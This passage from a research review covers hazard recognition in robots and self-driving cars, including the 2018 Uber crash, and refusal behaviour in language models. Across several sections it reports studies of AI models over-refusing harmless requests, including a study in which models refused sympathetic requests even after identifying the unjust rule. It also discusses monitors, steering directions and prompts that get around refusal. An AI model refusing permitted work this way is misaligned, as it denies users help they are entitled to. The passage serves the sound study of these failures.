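In the last two rows, both versions of the model flag about 90 percent of the unsafe scenes, but the one trained without the reward for boxes raises almost twice as many false alarms and describes the correct danger less often. Without that reward, the model learns to flag scenes without identifying what is wrong in them. Measuring only the share of unsafe scenes flagged would miss this difference.

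The test images come from the same editing process as the training images, which probably inflates HomeGuard's scores. On two outside test sets that include safe cases, MSSBench and SafeAgentBench, the 8-billion-parameter version still flagged 25.0 and 30.7 percent of the safe cases, compared with 27.1 and 43.7 percent for the untrained model. It caught many more of the dangers in both sets than the untrained model did, and its advice raised the share of tasks that a planner completed safely in a simulator from 29.5 to 45.7 percent.

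A guard model that watches a robot continuously must also raise the alarm at the right time. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 videos in which a household robot does something harmful, and marks when the robot starts to move toward the danger and when the harm occurs. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 94 percent of the videos, but in 67 percent it did so before the dangerous movement had begun. InternVL3.5-8B, which had the best overall score, was premature in 54 percent. A premature alarm here is a false alarm, because the robot is still doing something harmless. Since every video ends in harm, a model that always raised the alarm at the first frame would have a perfect detection rate.

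### Dangerous to which robot?

A wet floor can make a wheeled robot skid but doesn't affect a drone. The tests above mostly leave out such differences between robots because they cover household accidents in general. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) argue that robots that use a vision-language model to judge danger in general terms often detour around objects that look dangerous but cannot harm that particular robot. Such robots can also miss things that are dangerous only to them. A plain black bedsheet is harmless to most people, but a robot that navigates by tracking visual details can lose track of its position in front of one.

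In an alternative approach, the robot learns about hazards from experience. It first measures how closely it normally follows its planned path. When it strays much further than that, it records what happened and queries a vision-language model about which nearby object could have pushed it off course. If the model identifies a fan, the robot stores a numerical description of the fan's appearance so that it can recognize similar objects later.

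It also estimates how the disturbance varies in space. The space the fan occupies is divided into small cells with centers $c_j$. Simplified to a single spread $\ell$ in all directions, the expected disturbance at position $x$ is

$$f(x) = b + A\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $A$ is the strength and $b$ a constant background error, both fitted to the robot's own deviations. For one cell with $A = 0.4$ meters, $\ell = 1$ meter and $b = 0$, the robot should expect to drift 24 centimeters at a distance of 1 meter and 5 centimeters at 2 meters. It can then decide that passing at 2 meters is fine, whereas a fixed exclusion zone of 2.5 meters would forbid it.

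Ravie and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone in a warehouse with fans, vents and windows. The table compares this drone with one that only avoids obstacles and one that queries a model in advance about what might be dangerous. Path lengths are averages over successful flights, with standard deviations.

| | Flights survived | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 40.9% | 31.7 ± 8.7 m |
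| General list of dangers | 59.1% | 34.0 ± 10.9 m |
| Learning from disturbances | 81.8% | 29.3 ± 6.5 m |

The shorter path is consistent with the general list causing needless detours, but the spreads are wide and the average arrival times were almost equal (31.4 and 31.0 seconds). The survival figures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the two semantic methods differ by only five flights. The figures correspond to 9, 13 and 18 flights out of 22, although the paper reports 25 trials. The better evidence of excessive caution is that asking a model for possible dangers every four seconds produced 30 to 40 candidates in a 40-second flight with one real cause. Asking only after a disturbance gave correct answers 66 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model.

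With this method, a robot can learn only from hazards it survives, which is acceptable for a gust of air but not for a fall down a staircase. Although the robot learns from a fan's real effects, it recognizes other fans by their appearance, so it would presumably avoid one that is switched off. Ravie and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a single guess about the cause, and they suggest checking that guess over several encounters. Without this check, the robot may attribute the effect to an object that merely happened to be nearby.

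### Hazards that are not on the list

Many systems that detect objects for self-driving cars choose from a fixed list of classes, such as car, pedestrian and bicycle. Typically the network computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes on its list, whatever is in the picture. If "kangaroo" is not on the list, the classifier has to label a kangaroo as something else. Often this is "background", a class for regions that contain no object of interest, and then the planning software never receives the kangaroo as an object. A confident wrong label such as "pedestrian" at least keeps the car away from it. AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025), in *2COOOL*, warn that a vehicle can be "blind" to hazards outside its training labels. Adding classes helps with known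 omissions, but nobody can list every object that might fall onto a road.

AlShami and colleagues describe a benchmark for such cases, COOOL (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label). It has more than 200 dashcam videos, which include kangaroos, wild boars, debris, smoke and drifting plastic bags as well as ordinary traffic. Entrants had to determine when the driver reacts to a hazard, which object is the hazard, and what it is. The organizers supplied a box around every annotated object in every frame, without revealing which ones were hazards, so COOOL tests whether a system can pick out the dangerous object but not whether a car would have detected it in the first place.

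In *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024) describe the entry that came second among 32 teams. To detect the driver's reaction, they looked for sudden changes in the total area of the objects' bounding boxes or in the average movement of pixels between frames. To find the hazard, they favored objects near the center of the picture, which are usually in front of the car. They also ran general-purpose image classifiers on each object and treated anything outside a list of normal traffic as a hazard. A vision-language model then described the hazard. Their entry's error was a third lower than that of the organizers' baseline.

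How fast an object grows in the image can be used to estimate when it will arrive, whether it is a boar or a sofa. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the width grows from 40 to 44 pixels in 0.2 seconds, the object was 1.1 times as far away at the start as it is now. It has covered a tenth of its remaining distance in 0.2 seconds, so at constant speed it will arrive in 2 seconds. Picek and colleagues used a much cruder version, adding up the boxes of all objects and looking only for abrupt changes.

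Motion and position show whether the car and the object are likely to collide, which is the exposure part of risk. They don't show how bad the collision would be, because as the car approaches, a plastic bag and a concrete block of the same size appear to grow at the same rate. The list of normal traffic detects anomalies rather than hazards, so it flags the bag but not another car that is about to pull out.

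The scoring does little to discourage such false alarms. The formula Picek and colleagues give for hazard detection measures the share of true hazards that the system flags, averaged over frames, so a system that flagged every object would get a perfect score. A high hazard-detection score is therefore weak evidence that a system can distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones.

### The 2018 Uber crash

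On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It first labeled her a vehicle, then alternated between "other" and vehicle, then switched to bicycle, to "other", and back to bicycle.

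These changes mattered because the system predicted an object's path partly from its class and earlier positions, and it stopped using the earlier positions whenever the class changed. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so after a change of label the system could treat a woman steadily crossing the road as stationary, or assume that she would continue along her lane as a vehicle would. The earlier positions, which it no longer used, showed her moving toward the car's path. The system was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

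The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Better classification might have prevented the crash, as might a path prediction that used the object's earlier positions regardless of how it was labeled.

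Investigators could make that diagnosis because they had the system's internal records. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, issued recalls in 2026 over closed freeway lanes, but such a recall is not enough to show that a car failed to recognize danger. A car can enter a closed lane because it did not detect the barrier, because its map was out of date, or because its planner chose badly among options it had assessed correctly.

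## What makes language models refuse

A chatbot usually has to judge what somebody might do with its answer from the words of the request alone, whereas a robot can check whether a jar's lid is sealed before heating it. A chatbot that simply reacts to words like "kill" or "bomb" will misjudge harmless requests that contain them and harmful requests that don't.

### Over-refusal in 2023

XSTest, the test set that contrasts killing a person with killing a Python process, has 250 safe questions of ten types. Some contain figures of speech or words with two meanings. Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as weeds, or use it in a harmless setting, such as a video game. XSTest also has 200 unsafe questions, which help identify models that answer everything. The table shows the percentage of safe questions that each model refused in Röttger and colleagues' tests. A system prompt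 is text that a developer places before the user's message.

| | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe setting, although it usually recognized the setting. When asked how to kill someone in a video game, it declined to explain how, "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to *lexical overfitting*, or excessive sensitivity to particular words. In an example from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 2 declined to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

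Mistral 7B without a system prompt refused almost no safe requests, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe requests and still answered most of the safe ones, so a model could already do well on both.

The best models now rarely make these particular mistakes. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini, refuse only 0.4 to 2.8 percent of XSTest's safe questions. But they refuse 15.2 to 45.2 percent of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals. XSTest has been public since 2023, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar questions.

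### Harmless phrases in harmful training data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why models refuse harmless requests. Suppose the training data contain a request for help with a fake testimonial video, paired with a refusal. Most of the request is harmless, including "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. The example doesn't indicate which part warrants the refusal, so the model may learn to associate all of it with refusing. The paper calls the harmless parts *refusal triggers*.

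To test this, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful content and keep everything else. They then took an existing version of Llama 3 that had been modified to stop refusing, and trained it on the original harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary harmless requests paired with answers. This training raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless rewrites from 3.6 percent to 71.4 percent.

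GPT-4o also moved the rewrites further from the originals in steps. The table shows the refusal rates in percent for this model and for a Llama 2 model trained slightly differently.

| Version of the harmless request | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewrite | 71.4 | 66.9 |
| Same content in different words | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| One element dropped | 64.3 | 62.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 45.4 | 31.7 |

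Xue and colleagues emphasize that models refuse less as requests become less similar to the training data. Most of that drop came from removing content, while rewording alone made almost no difference. The models had apparently associated refusal more with the subject of the harmful requests than with their exact words. A subject can also be a surface cue, since a harmless request about filing cabinets stays harmless even if the training data include a burglary involving one.

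The trained Llama 3 model also refused 96 percent of grade-school math problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. This looks more like a general habit of refusing than a reaction to particular phrases. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary harmless training examples with 248 based on the refusal triggers, the model refused only 1 percent of the math problems, but the share of harmful requests it answered on one test rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent. These were small models that learned to refuse from a narrow dataset, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about commercial systems.

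### When network defenders ask for help

Test questions are usually invented, but for *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 real requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, but defenders have to talk about attacks to stop them. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall.

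The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The paper calls the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they contain different requests written by students, and those who used attack vocabulary may also have asked for riskier things. Refusal rates also varied by task, from 43.8 percent for making systems harder to attack to zero for analyzing logs.

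Keywords also account for few of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of these words, and that those requests produced about 37 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the keywords and any claims of authorization scored 0.572 on the measure that Zhou used for probes, where guessing gives 0.5. One that used a numerical summary of the whole text scored 0.827.

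The models evidently reacted to something broader than a list of forbidden words, which Campbell and colleagues think is similarity to harmful requests. However, a summary of the whole text also reflects what the student was asking for, so this result cannot show whether the models reacted to surface cues or to the likely consequences of an answer.

Models refused students more often when the students said they had permission, for example by mentioning their defending team (21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent otherwise). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. Models refused 50 percent of requests with both a keyword and a claim of permission, but that figure seems to come from only about ten requests.

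Xue and colleagues and Campbell and colleagues both detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miscount them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, compared with a judged rate of 20.9 percent, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. The method put Claude Opus 5's rate at 7.0 percent, compared with a judged rate of 11.5 percent, because that model refuses in a more conversational style.

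### Harm without a warning word

If models rely on cues to recognize harm, they should also miss harm when the cues are absent. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested this with 118 requests from users whom the system had identified as teenagers. Of these, 43 concerned substance use or sexual content. The other 75 asked for film or television recommendations, a request that is harmless from an adult but can lead a model to suggest something unsuitable for a teenager.

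All six models gave unsuitable answers more often to the innocent-sounding requests than to the openly sensitive ones, by 15 to 80 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B made no mistakes on the openly sensitive requests but gave unsuitable recommendations for 80 percent of the innocent-sounding ones, often films or shows with a mature rating. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had gaps of 54 and 48 points. An unsuitable film is a fairly mild harm, but the models had the user's age in both cases.

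The two sets of requests differ in many ways, so Misra and colleagues also changed a single phrase, for example turning "a good movie" into "an explicit movie". This made the request sound worse, but in five of the six models the share of unsuitable answers fell by roughly 15 to 57 points, largely because the models refused more often. With Gemini 3 Flash, the same kind of change raised the share by 57 to 60 points, presumably because the model often supplied what the user asked for.

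Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this swap may change the meaning of the request as well as its wording. Someone who asks for an explicit film wants something different from someone who asks for a good one, and refusing the request for an explicit film is reasonable. The comparison is still informative because a teenager should get suitable recommendations in either case. Most of these models considered the user's age much more when a word in the request suggested danger.

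Rewording can also hide a serious harm. Wu and colleagues reworded harmful requests while keeping their aim, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 35 to 73 percent. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 77 to 88 percent. Qwen answered 35 percent of the reworded requests when given a general safety instruction and 27 percent when told to consider the consequences of answering. Both are small models from before 2025.

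### Varying surface and outcome risk separately

CB-Bench, the test set that Wu and colleagues built around surface and outcome risk, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones. Testing for both errors prevents a model from scoring well by answering or refusing everything. The set has 600 requests in 150 matched groups, covering 15 topics in biotechnology, finance, computing, everyday skills and manufacturing. GPT-4o generated the requests, and the researchers selected the best groups by hand.

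Each group has two questions, one whose answer could do harm and one whose answer is supposed to be safe. Each question appears once after an alarming background sentence and once after an innocuous one, so the group has four requests, one for each combination of surface and outcome risk.

The two error rates measure how often changing only the background turns a right decision into a wrong one:

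- **Missed harm:** among groups where the model refuses the harmful question with the alarming background, the share where it answers the same question with the innocuous background.
- **Over-refusal:** among groups where the model answers the safe question with the innocuous background, the share where it refuses the same question with the alarming background.

The combined score is

$$\text{CB-Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{missed harm} \times \text{harmfulness} + \text{over-refusal} \times \text{helpfulness}),$$

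rescaled to run from 0 (best) to 1. GPT-4o rated harmfulness and helpfulness on five-point scales. An appendix describes the last factor as the helpfulness *lost* through refusal, which makes more sense, since a helpful refusal should not count as worse than an unhelpful one. The table shows the results for all 12 models, with the error rates in percent.

| | Missed harm | Over-refusal | CB-Score |
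|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary models* | | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.9 | 64.6 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 42.7 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.2 | 48.8 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.6 | 18.5 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 20.3 | 38.2 | 0.23 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 83.8 | 8.7 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 78.3 | 5.3 | 0.31 |
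| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 67.6 | 9.3 | 0.31 |
| QwQ 32B | 65.4 | 9.3 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 18.1 | 57.5 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.8 | 46.2 | 0.26 |

Every model made many mistakes, and the background clearly had a large influence, but Wu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models neglect outcome risk. If the two kinds of error count equally, the 12 models made the right decision in 54 to 71 percent of these mismatched cases, so they followed outcome risk somewhat more often than surface risk. Each model's two error rates add up to between 58 and 92 percent. The sum would be about 100 percent for a model that decided at random, with some fixed chance of answering, and 200 percent for a model that followed only surface risk.

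The missed-harm rate leaves out harmful questions that a model answers regardless of the background, so it can understate the danger of a model that seldom refuses. The combined score is less certain than the error rates because it depends on how harmful an answer seems. When three people rated a sample of 100 answers, they agreed on whether the model had refused in 84 percent of cases, but agreed to within one point on harmfulness in only 61 percent. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports a similar problem with two automatic judges, whose judgments had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance in borderline answers.

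The models that missed the least harm generally over-refused the most. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on XSB, a successor to XSTest. DeepSeek-R1 refused 4 percent of the safe requests and 81 percent of the unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL refused 27 percent of the safe ones (57 according to the paper's text) and 91 percent of the unsafe ones. This would be expected if models differed mainly in how sensitive they are to the same cues. But the trade-off isn't strict, since Qwen3 30B Instruct made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama 3.1 8B on CB-Bench.

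### Does reasoning make refusals worse?

Wu and colleagues claim that reasoning models are worse than ordinary models at working out consequences, even though they write out intermediate steps before answering. They say reasoning models consistently have higher combined scores, mainly because these models over-refuse more.

The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B has an over-refusal rate of 57.5 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for the ordinary version, while their rates of missed harm are almost the same.

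The DeepSeek models, which are *distilled* (trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model), show the reverse. They over-refuse only 5 to 9 percent of the time but miss 68 to 84 percent of hidden dangers. The distilled Llama 8B has a worse combined score than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B (0.35 against 0.24) because it misses far more harm. Averaged over the whole table, reasoning models over-refuse less than ordinary models (23 against 40 percent) but miss more harm (55 against 34 percent).

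GPT-OSS 20B, also a reasoning model, has a better combined score than three of the six ordinary models, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim about reasoning. The result more plausibly depends on what a model's training taught it about refusal, which may have differed a great deal between Qwen's reasoning model and the distilled ones. CB-Bench has only one closely matched pair, so it cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the other training.

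### Wording as evidence of intent

The main objection to this line of research is that wording can reveal a person's intentions, which affect how much harm an answer will do. A model that ignored a stated plan to hurt someone would predict the consequences of its answer less accurately.

A statement of intent is a surface cue, as defined earlier, because the answer would do the same damage if someone deleted the statement but kept the plan. Like the litter in the industrial yards, the statement can still improve predictions as long as it correlates with harm.

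How much a statement reveals about someone's intentions depends on who tends to make it. Suppose 1 percent of the people who ask a certain question mean harm. One in ten of them admits it, and one in 10,000 of the others says something similar, perhaps as a joke. Out of a million people, 1,000 who mean harm and 99 who don't will make the statement, so someone who makes it has a 91 percent chance of meaning harm. For people who don't make it, the chance falls only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. A model should therefore treat an announced bad intention as strong evidence of harm, but the lack of one as only weak evidence of safety. A claim to have a good purpose is also weak evidence, because anyone can make it.

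Refusing more often when users claim permission makes sense only if people with bad intentions make such claims more often than honest people do. That was false in the cyber-defense competition, where everyone was a defender, but the models couldn't know this. The study doesn't establish how often attackers make the same claims elsewhere.

Intent also matters only if the answer could help someone do harm. The word "kill" in the Python question does not justify refusing, because instructions for stopping a program would not help even a murderer hurt anyone. The objection is therefore weak against XSTest.

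This objection applies more strongly to CB-Bench, which places stated intentions in the background sentence and counts them as surface risk. In one group, a user admits to picking the neighbors' locks and asks what evidence courts use to establish criminal intent. CB-Bench classifies the question as safe, which it would be if a criminology student asked it. But the answer might help this user avoid leaving such evidence, so a refusal is defensible. In other cases, a user describes a planned attack but asks only about the legal penalties. Answering would probably do no harm, but a good response should also address the plan.

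Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the refusals are of this kind, so the over-refusal column is best read as an upper limit on mistaken refusals in these cases. The missed-harm column has a similar weakness, because answering some of the questions would do little harm if the innocuous backgrounds were true. Trainee locksmiths, for example, have to learn how locks work.

Even a sincere statement of intent can mislead a model into refusing. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote requests from users who openly want to get around a rule that is unjust or absurd, comes from an illegitimate authority, or should allow an exception. One user, for example, is a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Across 18 configurations, recent models, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, refused 75.4 percent of these requests, often even when helping required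 no dangerous knowledge.

The models discussed the reasons against the rule in 57.5 percent of cases, so they often refused even after identifying what was wrong with it. Rule-breaking accompanies harm in most training data, and it seems to trigger refusal by itself. The researchers discarded cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so the descriptions, at least, left little doubt about who was right. This weakens the possible defense that a model has only the user's side of the story.

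### Both errors in current frontier models

The small open models in CB-Bench are a poor guide to the best current systems. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's June card reports that the previous version also refused harmless requests very rarely, but showed some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In both cases, safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service reduced the problems.

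The six closed models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* refused between 59.7 and 98.4 percent of harmful requests. Together with the low XSTest rates, this suggests that the strongest models now make few obvious false alarms but still vary considerably in how often they refuse harmful requests.

Biology is an exception for at least some models. In *BioTIER* (2026), most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98 percent of harmless biology questions, but Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models refused noticeably more of them. Those refusals clustered around subjects close to dangerous ones, which suggests an overly cautious boundary rather than a tendency to refuse biology questions in general.

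*RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts written as legitimate research requests, found much higher rates. Three models refused more than half of the harmless requests. One of these, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9 percent of the harmless requests and 51.9 percent of the borderline ones, although a model that refused according to risk should refuse borderline requests more often. The reversal came from four areas of biology that involve design, so the model may have been reacting to the kind of task more than to the danger of each request.

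Some refusals come from a separate classifier that blocks the request or the answer, rather than from the language model itself, and many benchmarks combine both kinds into a single refusal rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity in Fable. According to the September system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless uses as a deliberate safety margin. A Fable user can therefore be refused an answer that the same model would give a Mythos user.

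## What language models represent internally about harm

A language model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. The answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. If the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, developers could tie that signal to refusal or use it in a monitor. Otherwise, the model has to learn the distinction. Zhou found that a vision-language model could encode a worker's distance from an excavator and still call a safe scene dangerous. Several groups have looked for the same kind of gap between what language models encode and what they output.

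### Probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token. These numbers are the activations. A linear probe takes the activations $h$ for a request and computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that harmful requests score above zero and harmless ones below.

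As with Zhou's probes, success on new requests shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Activations probably also reveal how long a request is, and a probe could learn to read off the length, but this would not show that length affects refusal. Steering can show such an effect. Researchers choose a direction $d$, often the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and add a multiple of it while the model is running:

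$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. If the model then behaves differently, the direction influences behavior, which probing can't establish because it only observes the activations. Steering needs a control because a hard enough push in any direction can disturb a model. It also shows the effect of a direction when amplified, which may be larger than its normal effect.

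### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Earlier research had found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal, and many researchers assumed that it also represented harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template. The template is the fixed text that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. Removing it made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that models often form the refusal there.

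The test looked at the model's mistakes, where it had accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of these requests grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model had accepted the request, so accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a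 request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence, since a direction that only produced refusals would not produce an affirmative answer. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word one might use to refuse. With a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No", as expected if the direction promoted negative words whatever the question. A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may directly elicit refusal words, which is a shallower kind of refusal.

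For some prompts designed to get around refusal, the refusal signal was low while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Training models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used that signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. On one class of reworded harmful requests to Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75 percent of the time, and Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, was right 17.8 percent of the time.

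Later work supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) finds it in certain layers of models from five families. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked it in 15 models, using requests that one model refused and another answered. For models $A$ and $B$, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that $A$'s internal harm score is higher for a random request that $A$ refused than for one that $A$ answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for $B$. Then

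$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Suppose each request received the same score from both models. Since $B$ answered everything that $A$ refused, a score that matched $A$'s refusals 70 percent of the time would match $B$'s only 30 percent of the time, and $\Pi$ would be 0. If each score followed its own model's decisions perfectly, $\Pi$ would be 1.

Latent Guard's median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. For comparison, a model's own probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word gave 0.45. The earlier signal therefore mostly reflects the request, while the later one largely reflects what the model will do. A monitor that uses the later signal will tend to miss the requests a model is most willing to answer.

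The internal information that refusal depends on seems to vary between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3 and copied parts of the activations from one request to its partner. Copying more of the moral information kept shifting the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal leveled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25 percent to zero and left moral judgment almost unchanged. In Llama, by contrast, refusal seemed to draw on broad moral content.

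The refusal direction can also cause refusals when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) derived this direction from general harmful and harmless requests, leaving out suicide and self-harm. The direction still predicted when models would refuse to engage with people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, and suppressing it reduced those refusals. But the replies did not reliably become safer, and some became riskier, so removing a mistaken refusal is not enough to produce a good response.

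### Outcome risk in the middle layers

Ordinary tests of harm probes rarely show whether a probe has learned to detect surface risk or outcome risk. Wu and colleagues used CB-Bench to distinguish the two in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained probes only on cases where surface risk and outcome risk matched, so a probe could succeed by detecting either one. They then tested the probes on cases where the two did not match, so a probe that had learned surface risk would get every answer wrong.

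Probes did poorly on the early layers, were almost perfect on the middle layers, and were less accurate on the late layers. Yet the model's own answers had a missed-harm rate of 60.6 percent and an over-refusal rate of 26.0 percent. The middle layers evidently contained a distinction that the model's answers often did not reflect. Accuracy might drop in the late layers because they increasingly prepare the reply. Mishra and colleagues found a similar shift at the end of the template, where the harm score began to follow the model's decision 40 to 50 percent of the way through the layers.

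The design of CB-Bench may have made the probe's task easier. Each question appears in both a matched and a mismatched case, so unless the training and test cases came from separate groups, a probe could do well by recognizing questions from its training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their probing captures only correlations. They did not steer the model along the probe's direction, so the experiment does not show whether the outcome risk encoded in the middle layers influences refusal.

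### Harm and sentence form

*Mood Matters* (2026) found that refusal varied with sentence form in all 16 models tested. To see whether the models still registered the harm, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes on requests in one form and tested the probes on the same kinds of request in eight forms. Accuracy was about 70 percent throughout. They concluded that the models recognize harm regardless of form and that some other signal interferes with refusal.

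They looked for that signal in a small model, Gemma-2 2B, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They searched the early layers for features that respond to sentence form and also push the model toward refusal. Amplifying one of these features turned all 97 of the model's answers to harmful requests into refusals. Amplifying random features by the same amounts did so in 18 percent of cases. For requests that sound harmful but aren't, amplifying the form feature turned 49 to 66 percent of answers into refusals, depending on the form.

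Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate" that depends jointly on harm and form. A simple sum would behave similarly. Suppose a harmful request adds 3 points toward refusal, one that only sounds harmful adds 1, the usual sentence form adds 2, and the model refuses at 4. The model then refuses harmful requests in the usual form but answers them in a form that adds nothing. If amplification raises the usual form's contribution to 3, the model also refuses requests that only sound harmful. The experiments don't distinguish between the two accounts, but in both, the form of a request affects refusal without changing what the answer could be used for.

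The steering result is strong evidence that this feature can cause refusals. It is weaker evidence of how much the feature normally matters, because the researchers selected it for its effect on the refusal signal and chose a strength that pushed the signal past its usual level for refusals. The random features had no such advantage. Weakening the feature suppressed only 23 percent of refusals, and only 8 percent turned into harmful answers. The feature may not be purely grammatical either, since its automatically generated label refers to actions as well as form.

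The evidence that recognition stays intact is weaker. The probe's 70 percent accuracy is modest, since guessing would give 50 percent. It is also an average, so it cannot show whether the model recognized the harm in the particular requests it went on to answer, which could be among the 30 percent the probe got wrong. The accuracy may be stable across forms because changing a sentence's form leaves most of its content words in place, in which case a classifier that only counted words might be just as stable.

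### How reliable are harm probes?

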